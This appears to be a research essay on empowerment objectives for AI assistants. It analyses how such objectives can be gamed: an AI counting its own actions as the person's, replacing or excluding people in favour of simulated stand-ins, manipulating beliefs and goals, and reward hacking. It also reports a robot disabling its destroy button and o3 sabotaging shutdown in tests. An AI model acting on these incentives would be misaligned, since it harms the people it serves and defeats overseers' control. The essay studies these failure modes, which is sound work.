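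All of this assumes the AI has been told which events are the person's actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists this assumption among its main limitations, since the actions may be hard to observe in practice, and leaves inferring them automatically to future work. An AI that inferred them would itself decide which actions count as the person's. For example, if it treated every message from a person's email account as the person's action, and had permission to send messages from that account, it would count its own messages as the person's actions too.

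An AI's actions can also be counted as the person's if the AI predicts what the person will do, and this is harder to notice. The AI in the switch example could predict all ten presses correctly and set the outcome before the person touches the switch. Over many sessions, the presses and outcomes would match perfectly, and an estimate of mutual information from the records could be as high as 10 bits. But if the person changed their mind at the sixth press, the outcome would stay the same, so they have 0 bits by the test of varying the presses. An estimator that learns only from records can't detect this unless the records include times when the person did something the AI hadn't predicted.

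Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, worry about AI systems of this kind. They propose a test in which an AI predicts a person's future choices, and suggest that above some level of accuracy (30% is their example) one could say the AI pre-empts the person's agency. They also argue that AI could increasingly cause what people do while people keep a false sense of being the cause. The second point seems stronger. A waiter may know what a regular customer will order without taking any control away from them, as long as a different order would bring a different meal. Accurate prediction becomes a problem when the AI acts on the prediction and stops responding to what the person actually chooses.

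Implants defeat a boundary drawn at the body. One device might read a movement signal from the brain and pass it to a paralysed arm, while another generates the signal itself. If the action channel is the movement of the arm, both devices give the person full credit. Even the switch test fails if a device decides which way the finger moves, because different presses would still produce different outcomes. The variation has to start somewhere that the device doesn't control, and for a device inside the brain it may be hard to say where that is. (Influence over the person's own choices is a large problem even without an implant.)

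Through delegation, a person may merge with an AI without ever deciding to. An assistant takes over their email, then their appointments and purchases, because that is the default setting. How much influence they keep depends on the controls that remain. If they can still take over any of the ten presses, they keep all 10 bits even if they never do, because capacity measures what they could do. If their only choices are to leave everything to the AI or to switch it off and get a fixed result, they have at most 1 bit. The composite of person and AI scores 10 bits in both cases.

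The second situation resembles a pattern in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies 695 documented incidents into 12 ways that interaction with an AI agent can fail. Across the incidents, users needed controls between full delegation and switching the agent off, but few interfaces offered them. What a person could know, see, stop and undo depended on how the agent was set up for use, not on the underlying model. Incident reports can't show how common these failures are, but they do suggest that people can lose influence through settings a designer could have chosen differently, even when no AI is trying to raise a score.

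### The lunar lander study

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on sharing controls with an empowering AI. The researchers believed their method was the first to use empowerment successfully with real people. They began with a simulation in which the helper and the person were clearly separate. A simulated human stood on a grid with blocks that only a robot could move. When blocks surrounded the human in the centre of the grid, a robot that maximised the human's empowerment freed them to reach their goal in all 100 trials. A robot that tried to infer the goal succeeded in 50% of trials when it considered every square a possible goal, because it sometimes put a block on the real one. With two candidate goals, one of them correct, it always succeeded and was faster than the empowering robot, taking 2.57 steps on average against 4.8.

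The study with people used Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very difficult. Du and colleagues gave each player a copilot, a program that received the player's commands and could replace them. The copilot got a reward for a successful landing but wasn't given the flags' location, so it had to rely on the state of the lander and the player's last 20 commands. It replaced a command only when it estimated that the command was sufficiently worse than the best available one.

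One version of the copilot also received an empowerment bonus:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

Du and colleagues estimated empowerment with a rough method that was fast enough to run during a game. From each state, they ran ten random trajectories and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. They chose the weight $c_{\text{emp}} = 0.001$ after trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots. The bonus helped most of these pilots. One that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of games on its own, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. For a pilot that tended to repeat its previous action, the bonus made almost no difference (38.4% without it and 37.3% with it).

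Twenty people then played 25 practice games each, followed by 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. Du and colleagues varied the order of the copilots so that practice wouldn't favour either one. Players landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). Players also found parts of the task easier with the empowerment copilot.

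The evidence about control is weaker. On a seven-point scale, players rated the empowerment copilot 4.7 for leaving them sufficient control and the ordinary one 3.6. They also agreed somewhat less that the empowerment copilot often overrode useful commands (4.5 against 5.35). Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest that the empowerment copilot kept the lander steadier but gave them less use of the side thrusters. Most managed to work with this.

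Du and colleagues report that with a larger weight on empowerment, the copilot instead tended to override the pilot and concentrate on hovering. This makes sense given the estimator, since a lander in the air can still end up in many more places than one on the ground. A better weight fixed the problem in this game, but Du and colleagues could find it because they knew that everybody wanted to land and could count the landings. Designers can't choose the weight this way for an assistant that is supposed to work without knowing the person's goal.

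The study of the hovering copilot didn't test whether a composite agent had pushed its human partner aside. When an AI overrides a person, their actions lose their effect, but everyone can still agree which actions were theirs. Redrawing the boundary makes the AI's own actions count as the person's. The copilot couldn't do this, because the designers had fixed both the formula and the signals that counted as the player's commands. The study is evidence that an AI will override people when a badly weighted score rewards it, but it leaves open whether an AI would alter the boundary if it could.

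The estimator had a related fault from the beginning. As Heitzig and Potham describe it, it measures the variance of the final states under a random policy. This shows how far the lander can move, regardless of whose commands get through. Du and colleagues note that the human's and the AI's empowerment are "coupled" here because both control the same lander. Salge and Polani had pointed out that control of a shared variable is a limited resource, so if one agent fully controls the lander's position, the other has no control over it. A score computed by varying only the player's commands, with the copilot's policy fixed, would have fallen towards zero as the copilot overrode more of them. It might still have favoured hovering, since a player in the air has more places to go, but it would have given the copilot a reason to let the player steer.

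### When the merged system is the person

A rule that never counted a device as part of the person would exclude too much. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, reject the usual view that the mind stops at the skin and skull. Their position, which they call active externalism, is that parts of the environment can play an active role in thinking. *The Extended Mind* compares three ways a Tetris player might rotate a falling shape to decide whether it will fit into a gap: in their head, on the screen by pressing a button, or, in the future, with a neural implant. The comparison is meant to show that where a computation happens doesn't settle whether it belongs to the player's thinking.

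Their other main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease. In the philosopher Brie Gertler's summary, Otto routinely writes down in a notebook useful information that most people would remember, and looks it up when he needs it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what ordinary memory does for other people, so its contents are among his beliefs. If they are right, an assistant would misjudge what Otto can do if it treated the notebook as just part of his surroundings, or if it scored him without the notebook. The second case is a problem for proposals to score a person with the AI absent.

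The argument matters for empowerment even if it isn't right in every detail, since few people would want a measure that treated a prosthetic hand's movements as something that merely happened near its owner. But if the location of a process doesn't decide whether it belongs to the person, a device doesn't become part of them just by being inside their skull. An implant that rotates a shape when the player wants it rotated may well be part of the player, but one that chooses where the shape should go is more like a second player.

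These cases differ first in who can vary the outcome. A prosthetic hand opens when its owner tries to open it and closes when they try to close it. The hand may contain a good deal of automatic control, perhaps to stop a glass from slipping, without weakening this connection. Otto can likewise change what he'll do tomorrow by writing something different today. In *The Notebook*, a short story in Philosophy Now, he has a laptop instead, and his nephew has installed a program on it for searching his notes. Otto stays in control if the program only finds what he wrote. If it started adding its own entries, he would act on them as readily as on his own notes, and a score that treated the laptop as Otto's memory would count the program's decisions as his.

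Influence isn't enough if the person can't tell what their actions will do, as in the earlier case of the encrypting box. Reddy and colleagues observe that randomly rearranging a keyboard's keys doesn't change the information from keys to characters, since each key still produces one character. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work through a case with two goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time. If somebody swaps the connections, the outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about which goal the person was pursuing, but the person never reaches that goal.

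Goal-attainment power does fall in such cases if the behaviour model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham also show that a robot with their objective would commit in advance to responding predictably, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. The understanding required is practical, like that of cyclists, who usually can't explain how they balance but still control the bicycle.

Being able to take off a prosthesis or close a laptop gives a person some protection if the device begins to work against them. But somebody with a pacemaker can't safely remove it, and nobody can remove their own memory, so something doesn't have to be removable to count as part of a person. Removability matters more when the added part makes its own decisions, but an empowerment objective doesn't reliably preserve it. Heitzig and Potham analyse a model in which a robot can enable or disable two buttons,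 one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive the person of its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to press either button too often, or the person has much more power with the robot than without it. The people who depend on the robot most may therefore be unable to pause it.

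An AI with an empowerment objective also differs from Otto's notebook in that it could raise its score by getting its own entries counted as his memories. This is a good reason not to let the AI decide which devices count as part of the person. The decision also can't be made once and for all. Cannell opens *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* by imagining that people may want to wear new bodies like clothes, and eventually to split and merge. A boundary at the skin would be useless for such people. The person could instead decide over time, adding a device once it has become part of how they act. The AI might still influence that decision, for example by recommending the device or by making life without it inconvenient.

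## Scoring copies, simulations and simpler substitutes

Even an AI that never counts its own actions as a person's could raise its score by changing whom it scores. It might run simulated people alongside the real ones, replace someone with a stand-in (a copy or simulation that is scored in their place), or stop counting a person who is difficult to help. Whether the AI gains more by adding or removing individuals depends on how the objective combines individual scores into one number.

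The simplest method is to add up the scores. A hundred simulated agents with 3 bits each contribute 300 bits, while a single person with 10 bits contributes 10. The AI wouldn't have to harm the person to gain the 300 bits. But simulations need hardware and electricity, and an AI maximizing the sum has no reason to leave either for the person if it could gain more bits by using them another way.

Averaging removes the reward for sheer numbers but rewards the AI for excluding or replacing people with low scores. Suppose nine people have 8 bits each and a tenth, who is ill, has 2. The average is 7.4. If the AI doubles the tenth person's score to 4 bits, the average rises to 7.6. If it stops counting them, the average rises to 8, and if it puts a program with 20 bits in their place, to 9.2. Replacing the people who are hardest to empower therefore raises the average most.

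### A rule that favours the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham were mainly worried about a different outcome, in which an AI makes a few people very powerful at everybody else's expense. In their 2026 paper, they derive a rule for combining scores from nine axioms, several of which come from welfare theory. The combined score $P$ depends only on the individual power scores and rises whenever one of them rises. It doesn't depend on whose scores they are (anonymity). Moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises it, as long as the stronger person doesn't end up the weaker. Some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to an equally powerful person makes up for them. And adding an all-powerful extra person changes nothing, a condition that Heitzig and Potham call disempowerment focus. With a few more technical conditions, this leads to

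$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

Here $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and $\xi > 0$ sets how strongly the rule favours the weak. Each person adds to the sum a term that is 1 if they have 0 bits of power and shrinks towards zero as their power grows. The sum therefore measures disempowerment, and $P$ is high when the sum is small.

With $\xi = 1$, the value that Heitzig and Potham chose in their 2025 version, somebody with 3 bits adds $2^{-3} = 1/8$. Two such people add 1/4, so $P = 2$. A third person with 3 bits raises the sum to 3/8 and lowers $P$ to about 1.42. Dropping one of the original two leaves 1/8 and raises $P$ to 3. The table compares this rule with the other two:

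| Scored population | Sum | Average | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with 3 bits each | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| A third individual with 3 bits joins | 9 | 3 | 1.42 |
| The AI stops counting one of the two | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One loses all their power but still counts | 3 | 1.5 | −0.17 |
| A stand-in with 10 bits replaces one | 13 | 6.5 | 2.99 |
| The AI treats the two as one agent with 6 bits | 6 | 6 | 6 |

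For $n$ equally powerful individuals, $P = \xi I - \log_2 n$, so each doubling of the population lowers $P$ by one bit. An AI with this objective therefore has no reason to fill a data centre with copies, but it does have a reason to exclude people. Adding an all-powerful person would leave $P$ unchanged and adding anyone weaker would lower it, so every real person in the population lowers $P$. Helping someone can therefore never raise $P$ as much as excluding them. For example, raising the second person in the table from 3 bits to 20 would bring $P$ to just under 3, but $P$ reaches 3 as soon as the AI stops counting that person. Taken literally, the formula gives an empty population a score of infinity.

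The rule protects people well as long as they are counted in the population. In the table, $P$ falls by more than two bits when somebody loses everything but stays in the population. Heitzig and Potham also prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, losing their last choice between two options, then raising up to $2^{\xi} - 1$ other people from 1 bit to any level can't make up for it. With $\xi = 1$, however, this guarantee covers only one other person. Suppose a company has created two simulated agents that are counted in the population, and they and a real person have 1 bit each, so that $P$ is −0.58. If the AI takes the real person's last bit and raises both simulations to 10 bits, $P$ rises to almost 0. The AI has no reason to create stand-ins under this rule, but it may still favour those that others have created.

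Anonymity causes a related problem. Among a fixed set of people, it is a fairness condition that stops the AI from preferring Alice to Bob. But if the set can change, it also lets the AI replace Alice with an equally powerful stand-in without lowering its score.

### Who decides the membership

Heitzig and Potham take the set of humans as given. If that set really is fixed, nobody gains by leaving a person out, and copies outside the set don't count. The incentive to exclude people arises only if the AI can influence membership, for example because its own classifier determines which objects are people, or because the set changes with births and deaths.

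Their warning about who counts as human also covers population ethics, which compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. The 2025 version says that such issues "might arise", and the 2026 version calls them likely. Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, and therefore wishful thinking. They are thinking especially of the human behaviour model, but a classifier that stopped recognising a very ill patient as a person would be convenient in the same way. Byrnes worries about an AI that deals with somebody's helplessness by no longer caring about them, which under this rule would raise the score more than helping would.

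The AI's attitude to births depends on whether newborns join the list of people it counts. Suppose a newborn has 0 bits, since it can bring about very little. If it joins the two people with 3 bits each, $P$ drops from 2 to −0.32. An AI that adds children to the list at birth therefore has a reason to prevent births, while one with a closed list gives the children no weight. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell suggests a different reason an AI might try to end reproduction, which is that having children takes much of people's resources. He expects this only when the AI serves a narrow group of specific humans, and thinks the tendency breaks down as the target widens towards all of humanity. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, widening the target wouldn't remove the tendency, because each newborn added would still lower the score.

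How the long-term objective scores a death depends on whether the world model keeps running afterwards. The objective combines moments much as $P$ combines people, so every ordinary moment lowers the total. For one person who would keep 3 bits for a very long time, with all the inequality and risk parameters at 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the long-term score is about −3.6. If the person dies at once and the model keeps running with them still on the list at 0 bits, the score is about −6.6, which is rightly worse. But if the model ends at the death, with a single final moment at 0 bits, the score is 0, the best of the three. Designers who notice this problem could avoid it by making the model run for the same length of time whatever happens.

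### Why simple stand-ins score well

An AI that can choose what to score has reasons to choose something simpler than a human. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss several of these reasons in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, where they ask what would happen if digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Some of their points about well-being also apply to empowerment.

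Digital minds could take fewer resources to create and support than humans, because software is quick to copy and needs no housing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so the same energy would support 120 digital minds for every human. If each had 3 bits of empowerment, they would add 360 bits to a summed score.

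Running faster can also raise a simulation's empowerment. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than brains, given enough hardware. The maximum channel capacity rises with the number of choices an agent makes, so if a person can have at most 6 bits a minute, a simulation of them running a thousand times faster could have up to 6,000. The simulation reaches that figure only if the world responds to each choice, which is easy to arrange when the world is simulated too.

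Digital minds could also be easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and one that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once. Such minds would be ideal for an AI that maximises satisfied preferences, but less useful for one that maximises empowerment. The first mind's only wish is already true, which leaves it nothing to choose, so it has 0 bits of empowerment. A better stand-in has many possible goals, all trivial. A program that can set ten switches any way it likes, and might want any of the 1,024 patterns, has 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a separate list of goals invites distortion and manipulation, since a list can divide some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest deriving the list from the states of the world instead. This would stop the AI from padding the list directly,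 but it could still create more states by adding switches to the world.

Simple agents are also attractive substitutes because the AI can calculate their power with confidence. To score a human, it must predict how often they would reach each goal, and it will expect them to make mistakes, change course or misunderstand. Suppose a person and a program can each reach any of eight goals, but the behaviour model predicts that the program will always succeed and the person will succeed 70% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, the program has 3 bits of power and the person about 1.97. Part of the gap may be real, and the rest may arise because the behaviour model predicts people less accurately than programs. The AI could remove both parts by replacing the person with the program.

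The estimator can also give scores that are too high. If the AI compares thousands of candidate stand-ins and picks the one with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one whose estimate is much too high. Heitzig and Potham limit their robot's degree of maximisation partly because some actions only seem empowering by their measure. Softer maximisation makes an extreme choice less likely, but it doesn't change which choices score best.

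If the objective sums power across individuals, these advantages give the AI a reason to add stand-ins. If it uses an average or $P$, they give the AI a reason to replace people with stand-ins, and possibly to keep replacing those with newer ones. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to encourage frequent erasure of "obsolete" digital minds, because a copy of the newest edition can take over immediately. An AI with an average-power objective would have the same reason to retire each generation of the individuals it scores.

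### How many individuals there are

All three rules require a count of individuals. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains that software is hard to count because a program isn't tied to particular hardware, and people can transmit, clone or fork it. Counting machines instead doesn't solve the problem, because one machine can run several separate models. The report considers measuring the amount of computation, which avoids the question of identity but leaves open what the number means. An objective that scored computation would also no longer measure any particular individual's empowerment.

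*How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, asks whether all copies of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, make up one agent. They may not, because the thing that has a coherent set of goals may also include shared memory, context or a group of subagents. Each copy would then be a separate agent whose success need not matter to the original. But the paper also cites shutdown tests by Palisade Research. In the initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and it resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". The paper takes the tests to suggest that at least some models care about their copies in a self-interested way. The effect of the wording is weak evidence for this, since a model might read the two prompts as different instructions. But if an AI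 did treat its own copies as itself, it might also treat a person's copies as that person, and regard a thriving copy as compensation for a neglected original.

Counting too few individuals can raise the AI's score, just as counting too many can. The last row of the table shows two people whom the AI treats as a single agent. If they act in separate parts of the world, their powers add up to 6 bits, by the same additivity that Heitzig and Potham require for one human with two independent sets of options. The sum doesn't change, but $P$ rises from 2 to 6. Cannell's idea of computing empowerment for humanity as one coordinated agent would have this effect on a much larger scale, and it would hide any inequality between people.

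### Which later individual is the person

A copy might also be the same person as the original, and so not a stand-in. Philosophers ask what it takes for somebody who exists now to exist at another time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes this from asking how we find out who is who. A court may rightly identify a criminal by their fingerprints, but the fingerprints don't make them that person, since they could survive without fingers and somebody else could have identical prints. An AI that recognises people by their faces, voices or accounts relies on this sort of evidence. The evidence is usually good because nobody has a reason to fake it, but an AI that gains from a match has a reason to do so.

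Asking a person whether they are the original or a copy may not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that scans whoever steps into one box and assembles a perfect duplicate in another. Both wake up with the same apparent memories, and each believes, for the same reasons, that they are the one who stepped in. If the technicians keep quiet, neither can find out who is right. An assistant would need a reliable record of what happened, and if it ran the machine itself, it would also keep that record.

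"The same person" is also ambiguous. When we say that illness has made somebody a different person, we mean that they still exist but have changed. Steiner's example of a resemblance threshold, from the discussion of Cannell's essay, measures this kind of change. Someone with advanced dementia might fall below the threshold and would usually have little power too. An AI that used the threshold would therefore score higher, under an average or under $P$, by leaving this patient out.

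The main accounts of survival disagree about what an AI should score after copying or uploading:

| Account of survival | A copy wakes and the original lives on | A scan destroys the brain and a computer runs the result | Electronic parts gradually replace the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Both, which is contradictory | The upload | The same person throughout |
| Psychological continuity without branching | Neither is the earlier person | The upload | The same person throughout |
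| Two people all along | Both, as separate people | The upload | The same person throughout |
| Bodily continuity | The original | Nobody, because the person has died | The person, while the organism lives |

The first three rows assume that copying a mind's contents preserves it in the right way, which supporters of psychological accounts dispute among themselves.

Psychological continuity means, roughly, that a later individual's beliefs, memories and intentions come from the earlier one's through a chain of causes. Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early 20th century accept some version of it. Fission shows most clearly why copies are a problem for it. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of someone's brain into a different empty head. Both patients are psychologically continuous with the original person, but one person can't be identical to two. If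 an AI's objective keeps a single label for the person, either patient could then receive that label. If the software picked whichever had more power, the AI could put all its effort into one patient and ignore the other.

One solution is to count a person as surviving only if they have a single continuer. The person then survives if half of the brain is lost but not if the surgeons save both halves. An AI that had to keep this person in its score would have a reason to destroy one half before the operation. If copying a mind's contents counts as continuity, even a harmless scan that produced a copy would end the original's life by this account, so an AI that used it could remove somebody from the population without touching them.

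The other solution, which David Lewis defended, is that Lefty and Righty both existed before the operation and shared one body, like two roads that run together before a fork. The number of people today then depends on what happens tomorrow. Somebody with 3 bits who will later divide already counts as two people and adds 6 bits to a sum. An AI that maximised a sum could therefore raise today's score by scheduling the operation. An AI that maximised $P$ would have a reason to cancel it, since the operation would lower the score from 3 to 2.

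The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a different conclusion from these cases. Few people who faced division would want a surgeon to destroy one half of their brain so that they could count as surviving. Parfit thought they have reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically continuous with them, whether or not that person is them. An AI that followed this view could score both continuers without deciding which was the original. Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks, among others, defend the importance of identity. Lewis and Parfit also argued over whether the idea that there were two people all along could preserve the common belief that identity is what matters.

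Parfit's view concerns what somebody has reason to care about before they divide. It doesn't imply that a hundred continuers are a hundred times as good as one, or that an AI may neglect the original once a copy exists. The original then has a future of their own, which the copy's success doesn't improve. An AI that empowered only the copy would fail the original on Parfit's account as well as on a bodily account of identity.

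Bodily accounts handle copying well because they treat the person as the living organism, so a copy is somebody new. They do worse with brain transplants, where they imply that the person stays behind with an empty head while somebody else wakes up with their memories. They also allow a person to go on existing in an irreversible vegetative state, which many psychological accounts do not. Including or excluding such a patient changes $P$ by as much as the newborn did, about 2.3 bits in that example. An AI free to choose its account of personal identity would therefore choose one that excludes the patient.

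Gradual replacement raises the question of what the AI should compare a person with. Direct memory can't be the standard, because an elderly woman may remember her career as a lawyer but not her student days, even though she remembered them well when she was a lawyer. Defenders of memory accounts therefore allow indirect links, and psychological continuity also uses a chain. But a chain sets no limit on the total change. Suppose an AI replaces a little of somebody's brain each month, and each month's person resembles the last by 99%. If the losses multiply, resemblance to the original falls below 80% after 23 months and is about 37% after 100, yet every month-to-month comparison passes. A direct comparison with the original, like Steiner's threshold, would detect the accumulated change.

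Uploading combines the problems of copying and gradual change. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two routes to a nonbiological mind: replacing parts of the brain over time, or scanning it and loading the result into a computer. The abstract of the published chapter, *Uploading* (2014), distinguishes destructive, gradual and nondestructive forms, and mentions one argument for optimism about uploading and one for pessimism. A pessimist could argue that when the original survives a nondestructive upload, the upload is evidently somebody else, and it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the upload into them. Gradual uploading gives an optimist a reply. If somebody survives the replacement of each small part over ten years, it is hard to see why they wouldn't survive the same process in an hour, which begins to look like a destructive scan.

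An AI can't learn from ordinary life whether a person's survival is bodily or psychological. Every time we judge that an adult has survived or died, their organism has survived or died too, so the records fit both accounts equally well. The accounts lead to different judgments only once somebody builds technology that separates a person's psychology from their organism, and Cannell expects an altruistic AGI to favour building it.

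## Changing what the person wants or can attain

Over months of conversation, an AI might change what the person it serves wants, believes and usually does, without uploading them, operating on their brain, or changing the action channel or the scored population. Whether this raises the AI's score depends on how the measure treats goals. Channel capacity doesn't depend on what the person wants, so the AI gains nothing directly by changing it. Goal-attainment power is calculated from a prediction of what the person would do for each possible goal, so it can be higher for a more predictable person. If the measure also gives extra weight to the person's current goals, the AI can raise the score by changing those goals.

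### Channel capacity and the person's choices

In the earlier hallway with four working doors, the person has 2 bits of empowerment. Suppose an assistant convinces them that only the second room is worth visiting, and they now walk through the second door every day. The other doors still work, so the maximum in the formula is still 2 bits. The assistant gains nothing by narrowing the person's interests, which is an advantage of the measure. But it also loses nothing, even though it now effectively decides where the person goes. If the AI has another reason to steer people, such as a company paying for visits to the second room, a channel-capacity term in its objective won't discourage this.

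Even the advantage gets weaker when the AI plans ahead. The maximum covers everything the person could do from a given state, but which state they end up in depends on what they actually do, and so on what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family who choose to have a child and then have far fewer options for where to go on holiday. They would not want an assistant to obstruct that choice to keep their options open.

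Suppose a person must choose between two doors. One leads to eight rooms, worth 3 bits, and the other to a home with two rooms, worth 1 bit. The person wants the home, and the AI predicts that they will choose it with probability 0.9. The expected capacity after the choice is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$ bits. If the AI persuades them to prefer the other door, so that the probability of choosing the home drops to 0.1, the expected capacity rises to 2.8 bits. The choice between the doors is worth 1 bit in both cases. An AI that adds up future capacity therefore has an indirect incentive to persuade people not to want anything that reduces their options.

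Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give someone the means to harm themselves only if it believes they most probably won't. Otherwise, the robot could withhold the means, but it could also try to change what the person wants until it was safe to provide the means.

### Fewer goals, more reliably reached

One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms for goal-attainment power, reliability preference, requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This is why the exponent $\zeta$ must be greater than 1.

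Suppose one goal already holds and the person could reach any of four others with probability 0.5. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, their power is

$$\log_2\left(1 + 4 \times 0.5^2\right) = \log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Now suppose they could reach two of the four with probability 0.9 and have no chance of reaching the other two:

$$\log_2\left(1 + 2 \times 0.9^2\right) = \log_2 2.62 \approx 1.39 \text{ bits}.$$

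The score has gone up even though the person has lost two goals. The four probabilities now add up to 1.8 instead of 2, so the person is slightly worse off even by a simple sum. With $\zeta = 1$, the original situation would score higher (1.58 bits against 1.49), but the order reverses once $\zeta$ passes about 1.18.

People would often agree with the higher score. Someone who half knows four languages may well prefer to speak two properly. But the list of goals doesn't record which ones the person cares about, so an AI that can teach any two of the languages has a reason to pick the two easiest to teach, even if the person's grandmother speaks one of the others.

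The AI can also help the person reach goals more reliably by changing how they behave. Heitzig and Potham sketch a behaviour model in which the person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses with limited rationality. The parameter $\beta$ from the menu example, which measures how reliably the person picks what they want, may vary from one state to another. They suggest that the AI might estimate it from observations, and cite work that classifies mental workload from electrical recordings of the brain. They note that this would give the AI an incentive to choose states where $\beta$ is larger.

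The robot can have a strong incentive to raise $\beta$. With four options and $\beta = 1$, the modelled person picks the option they want 48% of the time and has −0.15 bits of power. At $\beta = 3$, they pick it 87% of the time and have 1.60 bits. Redesigning the menu achieves far less, because at $\beta = 1$ the best menu has two options and gives only 0.10 bits.

A larger $\beta$ might mean that the person is rested and has clear information, which would be a good thing, but the robot could also raise $\beta$ by nudging them from an unusual route to their goal onto the usual one, whether or not the unusual one worked. The robot infers $\beta$ by comparing what people do with what they should do according to its model, so it may mistake an unusual route for repeated mistakes.

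Acting on a prediction can also make it true. An assistant that expects someone to want soup may stock the kitchen with nothing else, and the person will then eat soup. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a world model used for decisions will sometimes have to make such performative predictions, which influence what they predict. They suggest that asking the model counterfactual questions might help.

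The objective may even favour false beliefs. Suppose two neighbours would each repair half of a shared road, but only if they expected the other to do the same. Each correctly believes that the other won't. A robot could tell each that the other had promised to do it, and both could then reach more places. Heitzig and Potham list this kind of manipulation among the likely effects of their objective. They aren't sure that it is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased human power as they measure it. That defence depends on how much their measure leaves out, and the measure doesn't count being lied to as a loss. As a possible remedy, they propose penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what its own model predicts. The robot would then have a reason to share its model with them.

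### Estimators and predictable people

An estimator can favour predictable people even when the exact measure doesn't. Many learned estimators are variational, which means that they replace a quantity that is too hard to compute with a lower bound that a trained model can push upwards. For empowerment, the trained model is usually a decoder, which takes the outcome and guesses which action the person chose. If the decoder gives action $a$ the probability $q(a \mid s)$ after seeing outcome $s$, then

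$$I(A;S) \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a \mid s)\big].$$

The last term, the decoding term, is 0 when the decoder always identifies the right action with certainty, and negative otherwise. This is sensible because if the actions can be inferred from the outcomes, they must have affected those outcomes.

But a decoder can also guess well because the person nearly always does the same thing. The term $H(A)$, the uncertainty about the person's action, is supposed to correct for this. The table gives the estimates, in bits, for the hallway with four working doors:

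| How the person behaves | Probability the decoder gives the right door | Decoding term | Full estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all four doors equally | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses all four doors equally | 0.4 | −1.32 | 0.68 |
| Uses two doors equally | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always uses the same door | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The true channel capacity is 2 bits in every row. If a designer treats $H(A)$ as a constant and drops it, the person who always uses the same door scores as well as the one who uses all four with a perfect decoder, and better than the one whose decoder is still learning. The full estimate doesn't make that mistake, but it still puts the person who uses two doors above the person who uses four when the decoder is poor. An AI whose decoder struggles with varied behaviour could therefore gain by getting people to vary less. More training would improve the decoder, but only if the person went on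 using all four doors in the meantime. (Predictability has good uses too: developers have trained a coding assistant on the predictable parts of programmers' text.)

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a contrastive estimator, which learns to tell futures that really followed a situation from futures that didn't. It learns one representation of the present that includes the human's action, another that leaves it out, and a third of the future state. By comparing them, the assistant estimates

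$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a_h)}{P(s^+ \mid s)},$$

which says how much more likely the future state $s^+$ looks to someone who knows what the human just did. The average of this quantity is the mutual information between the action and the future. The assistant gets it as a reward and learns by trial and error.

The paper calls the resulting objective effective empowerment, because it uses the person's current behaviour instead of the maximum over everything they could do. The researchers chose it because they could collect samples only of how people were behaving. The objective doesn't favour people with fixed habits, because somebody who always does the same thing scores 0.

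Here the incentive is reversed, because an assistant that could influence a decided person could gain by making them indecisive. Someone who takes their favourite of the four doors 97% of the time, and each of the others 1% of the time, has 0.24 bits of effective empowerment in the hallway. If they were undecided and used all four equally, they would have 2 bits.

The paper proves that, for long enough horizons, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward for a person who chooses fairly rationally. But the proof draws the person's goals from a fixed distribution that covers all states evenly, so it doesn't apply to an AI that changes those goals. The paper also warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might find ways to hack the reward.

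### When the score follows what the person wants now

To take account of what the person actually wants, Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course, in which the AI starts out ignorant of what the person wants, learns about it over time, and gives each goal a weight according to how likely the person is to have it. By adjusting how fast the AI learns and forgets, designers could choose a point anywhere between an AI that purely empowers and one that purely assists. Individual power becomes

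$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g w(g)\, C(s,g)^{\zeta},$$

where the weights $w(g)$ add up to 1.

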